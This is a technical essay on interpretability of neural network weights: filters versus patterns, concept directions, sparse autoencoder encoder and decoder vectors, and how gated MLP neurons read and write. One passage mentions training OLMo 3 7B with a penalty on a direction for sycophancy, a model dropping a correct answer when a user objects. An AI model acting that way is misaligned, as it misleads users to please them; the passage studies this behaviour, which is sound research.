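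Adam weakens the alignment between a weight vector and its inputs. It keeps a running average of the gradient, which is still a sum of inputs, but divides each coordinate by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient, which turns the update away from the inputs. On the first step, Adam divides each coordinate by its own absolute value, so an input of (3, 0.1) with a positive coefficient moves w along (1, 1), which is 43 degrees away from the input. The vector (−0.1, 3) is at right angles to that input, but the update still increases its dot product with w. The division also depends on the coordinate axes, so training with Adam lacks the rotational symmetry that the architecture has.

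### A distractor turns the detector

Kindermans and colleagues use a two-dimensional example in which the best detector points well away from its feature. The signal has the direction (1, 0) and strength y. A distractor, which has nothing to do with y, has the direction (1, 1) and strength ε:

x = y (1, 0) + ε (1, 1) = (y + ε, ε)

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers y exactly, whatever the distractor's value, so the best weight vector is w = (1, −1). This vector is at right angles to the distractor and at 45 degrees to the signal. The second coordinate contains no signal, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the first one's. Someone who read w as a picture of the feature would wrongly conclude that the second coordinate falls when the feature is present.

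The optimal input is misleading here too. Among inputs of length √2, the vector (1, −1) gets the largest response, 2. This vector equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), which is twice the signal minus the distractor. The signal alone, scaled to the same length, gets only 1.41.

A weight vector can end up pointing in a different direction from the signal even though training builds it by adding up weighted inputs. Let y and ε have mean 0 and variance 1, start w at zero, and take gradient steps on half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, with a learning rate of 0.5. The weight vector moves to (0.5, 0), then (0.5, −0.25), then (0.63, −0.38), and eventually to (1, −1). The first step is along the signal because the distractor averages out of the sum. Later steps turn the vector away from the signal as they reduce the errors that the distractor still causes. In this example, the partly trained vector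 is therefore closer in direction to the signal than the final one is.

Kindermans and colleagues point out that the distractor largely determines the detector's direction. If the signal moves to (1, 0.5), the best vector is (2, −2), which has the same direction as before. If the distractor moves to (1, 2) instead, the best vector turns to (1, −0.5).

The two-dimensional case exaggerates the problem, because avoiding one distractor leaves only one line for the detector to lie along. In a larger space with strong distractors and weak noise that is equal in all directions, the best detector is approximately the signal direction minus its component in the distractors' span. With a single distractor that has a cosine of 0.1 to the signal, the detector still has a cosine of 0.995 to the signal. Fifty such distractors at right angles to each other reduce it to 0.71. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions,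 2,048 distractors in random directions have the same effect, because their span contains on average half of the signal's squared length. Whether a read vector in a language model resembles its feature therefore depends on how many other things vary strongly in the stream.

### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues distinguished between filters and patterns in the analysis of brain recordings. The filter is the weight vector that best reads a signal out of the data, and the pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

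To relate the two, measure x and the feature's strength z from their means, and choose w to minimize the average of (w · x − z)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σw = Cov(x, z)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of x, and Cov(x, z) is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and z. If a change in z moves x along v, and everything else in x is independent of z, then Cov(x, z) is Var(z) v. Therefore

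filter ∝ Σ⁻¹ · pattern, and pattern ∝ Σ · filter

As in the causal inner product, the inverse gives less weight to directions of large variation, and the detector has to avoid much of that variation. If the variances in the example are 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0).

The filter and pattern have the same direction when v is one of the principal axes of Σ. This includes the matched filter and the case where distractors are at right angles to the signal. The two directions match for every possible feature only if the activations vary equally in all directions. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine between a filter and its pattern is at least 2√κ / (1 + κ), which is 0.8 when κ is 4 but only about 0.2 when κ is 100. Real activations are so uneven that this bound guarantees little, although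 most features will have a higher cosine than the worst case.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for cases between the matched filter and pure cancellation. Suppose the signal is (1, 0), the distractor has variance 1 along the diagonal, and there is also noise with variance σ² in every direction. The best filter is then proportional to (1, −0.5 / (σ² + 0.5)). Without the noise, this is (1, −1). At σ² = 0.5 it is (1, −0.5), which is 27 degrees from the signal, and at σ² = 4.5 it is within 6 degrees. When the noise is strong, fully cancelling the distractor would add more noise through the second weight than it would remove.

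A researcher who has a filter and a sample of activations can recover the pattern. For a single output y = w · x, the conversion is

a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y) = Σw / Var(y)

There is no need to compute Σ itself. One can record x and y over a large amount of text and average the product of their deviations from the mean. For several filters at once, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the general formula of Haufe and colleagues, and applies it to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder:

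A = Σ W Σ_s⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, and Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. The inverse of Σ_s matters when those outputs are correlated. For example, if one neuron detects French and another detects mentions of Paris, converting the French neuron's filter alone gives a pattern that includes some of the Paris direction, but converting both filters together separates the two directions.

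Brain researchers now make such conversions before interpreting a decoder's weights. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* explains that weights fitted to electrical recordings may cancel irrelevant correlations instead of showing a brain response. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* makes the same point about classifiers of brain scans.

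The derivation assumes that w is the best possible detector of some z, which may not hold for a neuron. Training does not specify a z for the neuron to detect, and it may leave the neuron an imperfect detector. Suppose a neuron in the two-dimensional example has the read vector (1, 0), so its response includes the distractor. The conversion then gives (2, 1), a mixture of signal and distractor. This vector accurately describes what varies with the neuron's response in the data, but it is not the direction of any one feature.

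### Weights against patterns in an image classifier

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors matter in a real network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 dense layers. For each neuron, they used a candidate signal direction to estimate the signal in the neuron's input, then subtracted that estimate. They then fitted a linear function to predict the neuron's response from what remained. If the function still predicted the response well, the candidate had missed much of the signal. They fitted the candidates on half of the ImageNet training images and the linear function on the other half, then measured how well the function predicted responses on 50,000 images not used in either fit.

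Random directions removed almost none of the information. The neurons' own weight vectors removed some in the first layer, where they are apparently similar to the patterns, but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. Patterns learned from data removed much more in every layer. However, Kindermans and colleagues derived these patterns by minimizing the same correlation that the test measures. This gave the patterns an advantage, so their good result is less informative than the weight vectors' poor one.

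Because ReLU discards negative pre-activations, a neuron's weights need to cancel only the distractors that occur among inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated two patterns per neuron, one from inputs with a positive pre-activation and one from the rest. Using two patterns worked better than using one in the dense layers but made little difference in most convolutional layers.

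It also made a large difference in a second test. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their contribution to the classification according to each method, and replaced the top-ranked patches with their average colour. If a ranking is good, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. The two-part patterns made it fall fastest by a wide margin, while single patterns did worse than the plain weight vectors. So converting a weight vector to a pattern does not guarantee a better explanation, and for a neuron with a threshold it seems wise to compute the pattern from the inputs that activate it.

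VGG-16 has no residual stream, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so its weights have a lot of correlated input to cancel. Based on these results, read vectors in transformers probably also diverge from their patterns, but we can't estimate how far.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers face the same choice when looking for the direction of a known concept. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept such as "contains a band-aid". Researchers usually find one by training a linear probe for the concept and taking its weight vector, which is a filter. Pahde and colleagues propose using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it.

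To find the true direction for comparison, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They then ran a network on the same image with and without the concept and measured the change in its activations. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, patterns had a higher cosine with this change than filters did. Filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand improved the filters' directions, but the patterns were still closer to the true one.

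The difference had practical consequences. Pahde and colleagues had put the timestamps on 1 percent of the melanoma images and on no other class, so the classifier learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained it further with a penalty on how much its output changes along the estimated timestamp direction. For VGG-16, the results were as follows:

| Direction penalized | Accuracy without timestamps | Accuracy with a timestamp on every image | Share of relevance on the timestamp |
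|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Filter (lasso) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Filter (ridge) | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Filter (support vector machine) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Filter (logistic) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Pattern | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The four filters come from different methods of fitting a linear classifier. The last column is the share of the prediction that an attribution method assigns to the timestamp's pixels.

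The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On the X-rays, another network, ResNet-18, reached an accuracy of 0.74 on brightened images with the best filter and 0.67 with the pattern. Real band-aids in the skin photographs had affected ResNet-18 little to begin with, and the choice of direction made no difference to its accuracy there.

Filters can also be misleading about whether a model uses a concept. Pahde and colleagues took a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a concept with direction (1, 1). The dot product of these vectors is zero, so the concept cannot affect the model's output. The sensitivity computed with the pattern was correctly zero, but the sensitivity computed with the filter depended on the direction of an unrelated distractor and could make the model appear sensitive to the concept.

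They still recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present in a given input, since classifier training fits filters to that task. A neuron's read vector has a similar task, so we should expect it to behave like a filter. A read vector that detects a feature well may therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents that feature.

### Removing a filter or a pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire apply the distinction to training in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They want to stop models from relying on a chosen concept, such as an applicant's gender, while keeping the concept detectable. They penalize changes in the model's output when the activations move along the concept's direction, so they have to decide which direction to use.

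The two-dimensional example shows why a filter can fail here. Suppose the output is the dot product of x with r = (1, 1). Since r has zero dot product with the filter (1, −1), a penalty along the filter is zero. But r has a dot product of 1 with the pattern (1, 0), so the output still changes whenever the signal does.

Fel and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird had a land background. A classifier can label these training images correctly using the background alone. They froze an existing vision model, DINOv2, and trained a classifier on its activations with the penalty. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 90 percent when they penalized the difference of means and about 80 percent when they penalized the weight vector of a logistic probe.

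They also tried a range of directions between the two and beyond. Let R² be the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' position along a direction, and V the variance along that direction. For each value of γ, they chose the direction that maximizes

R² V^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the result is the least-squares filter. At γ = 1, the result is the difference of means, and for very large γ it approaches the direction of greatest variance, regardless of the concept. Accuracy was lowest at γ = 0, at 61 to 63 percent. It rose quickly as γ increased, was roughly level between 1 and 2, and then fell again. The paper's explanation is that a good filter may detect the concept along a direction in which the activations barely vary, so the classifier can still use the directions in which they vary a lot.

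To remove a direction of length 1, one subtracts the activation's component along it. Removing the filter from x = (y + ε, ε) leaves (y/2 + ε)(1, 1), which still contains y. If y and ε have variance 1, a new linear probe on what is left has a correlation of 0.45 with y. Removing the pattern leaves (0, ε), which contains no y. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting a multiple of a single direction from each activation can remove all linearly readable information about the concept only if that direction is the pattern.

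The best removal uses both vectors. Reading y with the filter and subtracting that much of the pattern gives

x − (w · x)(1, 0) = (ε, ε)

This approach, which the existing method LEACE uses, removes the signal and leaves the distractor unchanged. Removing the pattern alone also destroyed the distractor's first coordinate.

Even then, LEACE removes only what a linear probe can detect. When Fel and colleagues applied it at the ninth layer of DINOv2 and let the whole model continue training, a newly fitted linear probe for the background scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, but the activations still varied in different directions for the two backgrounds. Later layers converted this difference back into a linear one, which linear probes could detect within two layers.

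A detector can also become less accurate as training moves the feature. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 7B with a penalty for relying on a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. The original direction's score as a detector fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but the concept was still linearly readable, since a newly fitted linear probe remained perfect.

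### Encoder and decoder vectors

A sparse autoencoder learns both a filter and a pattern for every feature. Fel and colleagues point out that the filter is the encoder row and the pattern is the decoder column.

For example, let x = f₁ (1, 0) + f₂ (1, 1), where f₁ and f₂ are never negative. The decoder columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the encoder rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover f₁ and f₂ exactly. Each row has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's column and 0 with the other's, but it points 45 degrees away from its own column. The rows could equal the columns here only if the two features were at right angles. An autoencoder that used the same vector for reading and writing could not cancel the overlap between the two features.

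The training objective leads to the same relation. If we hold the encoder fixed and choose the decoder that minimizes the squared reconstruction error, the solution is

W_dec = Cov(x, f) Cov(f)⁻¹

For a linear encoder, this is exactly Haufe and colleagues' formula for converting several filters to patterns. A real SAE also applies a nonlinear function and often limits the length of its decoder columns. It has more features than dimensions, so its encoder cannot cancel every overlap. Instead, it relies on few features being active at once and on biases that keep small overlaps below the threshold.

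Fel and colleagues cite feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs, as evidence that a feature's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions in practice. In absorption, a general feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on a word that has its own, more specific feature. The general feature's encoder row bends away from the specific feature, while its decoder column does not. They conclude that the encoder row should be used to detect a feature, and the decoder column to specify which direction a model should not rely on. They base this on the roles of the two matrices and do not measure the angles between encoder rows and decoder columns in language models.

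### What a weight direction establishes

The direction of a neuron's read vector w shows what raises the neuron's response. The virtual weight w · u describes the effect of an earlier component's write vector u, whether or not w resembles any feature. Converting w to a pattern before taking the dot product would give the wrong answer.

The direction of a neuron's weight vector does not, by itself, show which direction the model writes the detected feature along. When the distractor is (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) is, up to its length, the best detector for a signal along (1, 0), (0, −1) or (3, 1). Telling these cases apart requires activations from the model.

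To match a read vector w to a known feature, one should take the dot product of w with the feature's pattern v, such as a difference of means or a decoder column. This is because increasing the feature's strength by 1 moves the stream by v and changes the pre-activation by w · v. A probe's weight vector is a filter, like w, and the two may look alike because they cancel the same distractors.

The feature with the highest cosine may not account for most of the neuron's responses, because how often each feature occurs also matters. An independent feature contributes (w · v)² Var(z) to the variance of the pre-activation. Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.5 with w and occurs in one token in a million, while another has a cosine of 0.1 and occurs in one token in ten. If both are equally strong when present, the second contributes about 3,600 times as much variance. But if the neuron's threshold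 is high enough, only the rare feature will activate it.

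## What MLP neurons read

The simplest MLP neurons have a single read vector. GPT-2 (2019) has these plain neurons, and much of the early research on what neurons detect is about them. As before, w is the neuron's read vector, b its bias, u its write vector and x̂ the normalized stream.

GPT-2's nonlinear function is GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. Suppose w = (1, 1), b = −1 and u = (0, 1). For x̂ = (2, 1), the pre-activation is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. ReLU would return 2, while GELU would return 1.95, so the neuron adds (0, 1.95) to the stream. For x̂ = (−1, 1), the pre-activation is −1. ReLU would return 0, while GELU would return −0.16, so the neuron subtracts 0.16 times its write vector. Researchers often treat these small negative values as zero, which is usually harmless.

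### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares an MLP layer to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The read vectors are the keys and the write vectors are the values. The dot product of the stream with a key measures how well the current text matches that key. The layer returns the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its key's activation. Hundreds of keys match at once, to different degrees, whereas only one key matches in a dictionary.

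"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, ten per layer, the paper collected the 25 training passages that activated the neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. One neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, were more common in the first nine layers, while patterns of meaning were more common in later layers.

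The patterns can overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron does not imply 3.6 unrelated features. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the students listed both "ends with the word 'press'" and "related to news". A bigger weakness is that they saw only the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, a tiny part of the text that activates it. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, so the average neuron must be active on a large share of inputs.

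"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines what the values, or write vectors, do by taking the dot product of each one with every token's output vector. This vocabulary projection shows which tokens a value would favour if the model added it just before computing the token scores. The paper then compares each value's top token with the token that came next in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5 percent from the eleventh layer on.

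That is thousands of times the 0.0004 percent expected from a uniformly random guess, but that baseline is weak, since a value that always favoured "the" would also beat it. Some individual cases are more convincing. One neuron's value favoured "each", and "each" was the next word in 68 percent of the 50 passages that most activated its key, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other. But in at least 68 percent of inputs, the layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its values ranked first, so labelling every neuron correctly would not be enough to tell what the layer predicts.

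*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the comparison with a memory. Its title states its conclusion, which goes against the common view that single neurons are too muddled to study.

### Neurons that write what they read

If read vectors are detectors, they should separate inputs with a property from inputs without it better than other directions. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Medium by comparing a layer's read vectors with five other sets of directions: the layer's write vectors, the singular vectors of its input matrix, the singular vectors of its output matrix, the single coordinates of the residual stream, and the main directions in which activations vary.

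The properties were mostly grammatical, such as being a plural noun or the subject of a sentence. For each one, Kearney took 5,000 tokens with the property and 5,000 without it. He used half of them to choose the best direction in each set and a cutoff for its dot product, then measured accuracy on the other half. Read vectors did best for the large majority of properties. At one point in layer 5, for example, the best read vector detected repeated tokens with 0.94 accuracy, while the best write vector reached 0.87 and the best direction from any other set reached 0.62. Some properties had no good detector. For example, no direction detected the third-to-last token of a sentence with accuracy above 0.66.

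An MLP has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so Kearney had four times as many read vectors as coordinates to choose from, which gave the read vectors an unfair advantage. But there were just as many write vectors, and they usually did worse than the read vectors, as we would expect if read vectors are filters.

Kearney also computed the cosine between every write vector and every read vector in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, a larger open model. A layer's write vectors generally aligned best with the read vectors of the same layer, even though those are applied before the layer writes its output. He had expected the best alignment to be with the read vectors of the next few layers, which could use that output. In many neurons, the write vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the neuron's own read vector, or nearly the opposite direction.

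Kearney calls neurons that remove the feature they detect erase neurons. Suppose one has input weights w = (1, 0) and output weights u = (−0.8, 0). If we ignore normalization and use ReLU, a stream of (3, 1) gives an activation of 3, so the neuron adds (−2.4, 0) and leaves (0.6, 1), which removes most of the feature. Kearney suggests that a model needs erase neurons because the stream has limited room, and removing old information makes room for new information that helps later layers. What he calls preserve neurons instead strengthen a feature that the overlapping outputs of other neurons might otherwise obscure.

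To check this, he took a few examples from layer 1 of GPT-2 and measured the correlation between two dot products with w, that of the stream before the MLP and that of the MLP's whole output. Removing a single erase neuron raised the correlation substantially, while removing a preserve neuron made it vanish or turn negative. These neurons therefore do have the effects, but he chose them from the layer where they seemed most common, and the experiment does not show whether the model's predictions depend on these effects.

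### Two read vectors and four combinations of signs

Most current models have replaced plain neurons with gated ones. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as users of SwiGLU, a gated design that dates from 2020. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector and a linear-input vector, and its activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x̂) × (w_in · x̂), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

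Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, to −0.28 at its lowest. The activation can therefore have either sign:

| w_gate · x̂ | w_in · x̂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

A gated neuron usually activates strongly only when its gate is positive, and the sign of its linear input then determines whether it adds or subtracts its write vector. A plain neuron can add its write vector but can barely subtract it. Gated neurons are therefore harder to label, since one neuron may respond to two quite different sets of inputs with opposite effects.

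Reversing both the linear-input vector and the write vector changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel:

Swish(w_gate · x̂) × (−w_in · x̂) × (−u) = Swish(w_gate · x̂) × (w_in · x̂) × u

Reversing these two vectors is the rescaling described earlier with a factor of −1, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that any nonzero factor leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Whether a linear-input row points toward "dog" or away from it is therefore an accident of training, and only the sign of its cosine with the write vector carries information. Reversing the gate vector does change the neuron's behavior, because Swish(3) is 2.86 but Swish(−3) is −0.14.

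### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze extended the comparison of read and write vectors to 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each neuron has three vectors and so three cosines. They sort neurons by two of these, the cosine of the write vector with the linear input and its cosine with the gate, and ignore the sign of the second because the reversal above can change it. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes, shown here with their shares of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo 7B:

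| Class | Cosine of linear input and write vector | Size of the cosine of gate and write vector | Share in OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
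| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

When its gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron adds more of roughly the linear-input direction if the stream contains that direction, and more of the opposite if the stream contains the opposite. A conditional depletion neuron weakens whichever of the two is present. In a proportional change neuron, the gate detects the direction that the neuron writes, and the linear input sets how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither read vector detects.

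In Llama 3.2 3B, 25 percent of neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share reaches 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. In all 12 models, this class dominates the early-middle layers, and the median cosine between the linear input and write vectors falls below zero near the final layer. GPT-2, which has plain neurons, shows the reverse order, with depletion mostly in earlier layers, so results about plain neurons may not carry over to gated ones.

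Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the early-middle neurons help with recalling facts. Recall seems to begin with the model adding related information to its representation of a name. The late neurons may remove information that the next prediction does not need. Gerstner and Schütze have not tested either idea by switching neurons off.

A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but two vectors with that cosine are still 60 degrees apart, so the cutoff is a loose standard for saying that a neuron writes what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze found hardly any neurons with a cosine near 1. They think most of the neurons that pass the cutoff add something related to what they detect, for example Dublin when the stream represents Ireland. The data also has no gap at 0.5. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class have cosines clearly different from zero, so the figure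 of 25 percent depends heavily on the choice of cutoff.

A neuron's class is also not enough to predict its effect on every input. A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B has a linear-input vector that points toward the token "again", while its gate and write vectors point away from it. When "again" is a plausible but not a strong candidate for the next word, as after "once", the gate's dot product is slightly negative, and so is Swish's output. The linear input is positive, so the activation is negative. Subtracting a write vector that points away from "again" makes "again" more likely, which is the opposite of depletion.

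### Double checking

In most gated neurons, the gate and linear-input vectors are nearly at right angles, but Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons in which both seem to detect the same concept. They call this double checking.

If w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), the two vectors are at right angles, but (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A concept represented along (1, 1) therefore raises both dot products, and the neuron activates strongly. Ignoring the small effects of a negative gate, a neuron whose read vectors were both (1, 0) would have a positive activation on every input whose first coordinate is positive, which is half the plane. With the two vectors at right angles, both coordinates have to be positive, so the activation is positive on only a quarter of the plane. Multiplying two detectors makes the neuron more selective than either one alone, even without a bias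 to raise the threshold.

In OLMo 7B, for example, one neuron promotes the word "there" after phrases such as "here or". Its gate and linear input weight vectors have a cosine similarity of only −0.03, but projecting both onto the vocabulary suggests that they use different aspects to detect places like "here". Gerstner and Schütze chose case studies that were easy to interpret and came from the last few layers, and they acknowledge that other neurons may be less clear.

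If a neuron double-checks, neither of its read vectors points at the concept. One can work out which direction does. When the gate is wide open, Swish(z) is almost z, so the activation is roughly the product of two dot products. Write g for the gate vector and w for the linear-input vector. The product of their dot products with x is

(g · x)(w · x) = ¼ [((g + w) · x)² − ((g − w) · x)²]

If g and w have the same length, then among inputs of a given length, the one along g + w gives the largest positive activation, and the one along g − w gives the most negative activation with an open gate. In the example, these directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

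Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use these two directions to treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. The two directions are roughly at right angles when g and w have similar lengths, because (g + w) · (g − w) equals |g|² − |w|². The paper instead attributes this to the gate and linear input being roughly at right angles to each other. Dividing g and w by their lengths before adding them is safer, because the rescaling above can change the direction of their sum without changing the model.

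Transcoders provide some independent support for these directions. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its training uses the layer's inputs and outputs but not the weights of individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. The feature's read vector has a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's sum or difference, and its write vector matches the neuron's equally well. In late layers, such features account for around half or more of all feature activations.

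The two directions describe only strong activations. In an automated test of how distinct a feature's activating texts are, the strongest activations of neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as those of transcoder features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons scored noticeably worse because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

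### Reversing a row that matches a concept

The studies so far mostly start from neurons and look for a description. In *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal*, Davies, Iacovides and Mandic (2024) instead started from a concept, found the rows in Llama 3.1 8B that point toward it, and changed them.

To remove Sherlock Holmes, they wrote a long description of him, ended it with "This is a description of", and recorded the vector from which the model predicts the next token. They then made more than 11 million copies of this vector with different random noise, kept the copies that gave the token "Sherlock" a probability of at least 0.95, and averaged them. The average was their target vector. They computed its cosine with all 917,504 gate and linear-input rows and replaced the best match by the target vector reversed:

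w_new = −v / ‖v‖₃, where ‖v‖₃ = (Σ |v_i|³)^(1/3)

One replacement reduced the probability of "Sherlock" after a description of Sherlock Holmes from 0.41 to 0.00. The probability for Saturn fell from 0.77 to 0.00 after four replacements, and for Voldemort from 0.19 to 0.00 after three. The edited model also lost the association in the other direction, and continued "Sherlock Holmes is" by describing a high-quality game. Replacing one row for "dog" also reduced the probabilities of "chien" and "Hund" to 0.00 after descriptions in French and German. Davies and colleagues think this is because Llama models represent concepts internally in English.

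They measured side effects after removing five concepts from the same model. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the median KL divergence between the old and new probabilities for the next token was 0.0015. This measure is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. On the Wikipedia pages of the removed concepts, it ranged from 0.09 for "dog" to 0.89 for Sherlock Holmes, 60 to 590 times as high. The edits evidently change predictions on these pages far more than on average text. The measurement does not cover close relatives of the concepts, such as other planets or other fictional detectives, where collateral damage is most likely.

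The experiment shows less clearly which direction read vectors have, because Davies and colleagues do not give the cosines of the rows they replaced. They recommend lowering the cosine threshold gradually until the concept disappears. Chance alone can produce a cosine of about 0.08 in a search this large, so a cosine of 0.1 for the "Sherlock" row would be much weaker evidence than 0.5.

The target vector is partly an activation and partly a filter for the token "Sherlock", so it is also not a pure representation of Sherlock Holmes. Averaging cancels the noise in directions that do not affect the token's score, which leaves everything else in the original vector unchanged. It adds a shift toward directions that raise the token's probability.

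The edit changes a row's length as well as its direction. Dividing a vector of 4,096 entries by its 3-norm gives it a length between 1 and 4, or about 3.4 if the entries are normally distributed. Davies and colleagues do not report the original rows' lengths, and they note that they did not try to optimize the new length.

Reversing a row doesn't necessarily switch its neuron off. Reversing a gate row does keep the gate nearly closed when the concept is present, but *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) describes the single-row edit as a change to the up-projection, which is the linear input. Suppose the original up-projection row gave a dot product of 2 for Sherlock Holmes and the new one gives −6. If the gate is open, the neuron now subtracts three times as much of its write vector as it used to add. The probability of "Sherlock" may fall to zero because the neuron's output lowers it,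 even if the rest of the model still represents him. Setting the row to zero would have tested whether the model depends on this detector. Reversing the row without changing its length would have shown how much the length contributes.

TARS also misses linear-input rows that point directly away from the concept, because it searches only for large positive cosines. By the sign symmetry, these rows can detect the concept just as well as rows that point toward it. If the signs are evenly split, the search misses half of the relevant linear-input rows. Whether reversing a row suppresses or promotes the concept depends on the neuron's write vector, which the search does not use.

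### Decoding rows into tokens

Davies followed TARS with a method that needs neither a description of the concept nor any text. It projects every linear-input row onto the vocabulary and converts the results into token probabilities. To find the neuron most specialized in a token, it divides the token's probability for each row by the average of that row's 100 highest probabilities. Projecting all 458,752 linear-input rows of Llama 3.1 8B took less than eight seconds on one graphics card.

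The clearest match for "dog" was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, whose row also matches "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. For "California", it was neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer. That neuron's row also matches "Sacramento" and "LA". Such clusters of related tokens are unlikely to arise by chance, so these rows contain information about dogs and California. However, the method compares a read vector with output vectors, which are also filters, so shared distractors may account for part of the similarity. A concept may also strongly affect a neuron without being a likely next word.

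Davies tested the two neurons by clamping them, or replacing each neuron's computed value with a fixed number. With the "dog" neuron clamped at large positive values, the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" rose above 0.9. At large negative values, it fell to zero. He also clamped the neuron at 145 in Meta's chat-tuned version of the model and asked for its favourite animal. In every answer he reports, the model talked about dogs. Without the clamp, it also mentioned elephants, cats and sloths.

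These results are evidence about the write vector, because clamping replaces the number that the read vector would have produced. The model would behave the same if the read vector had pointed anywhere else. To test the read vector, one would leave the neuron unclamped and measure whether it responds more to dogs than to other subjects. Clamping does show that this neuron writes in favour of the token that its read vector resembles, as the neurons with aligned read and write vectors do.

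The "California" neuron behaved the opposite way. When Davies clamped it at a large negative value, the probability of "California" after "I live in" rose to almost 1. He calls this curious and does not explain the sign. One possible explanation, which I infer from the weights' roles and Davies did not test, is that the neuron's read vector points toward "California" and its write vector points away from it. Subtracting the write vector would then raise the token's probability. If so, this is a depletion neuron or a conditional depletion neuron, which are most common in late layers.

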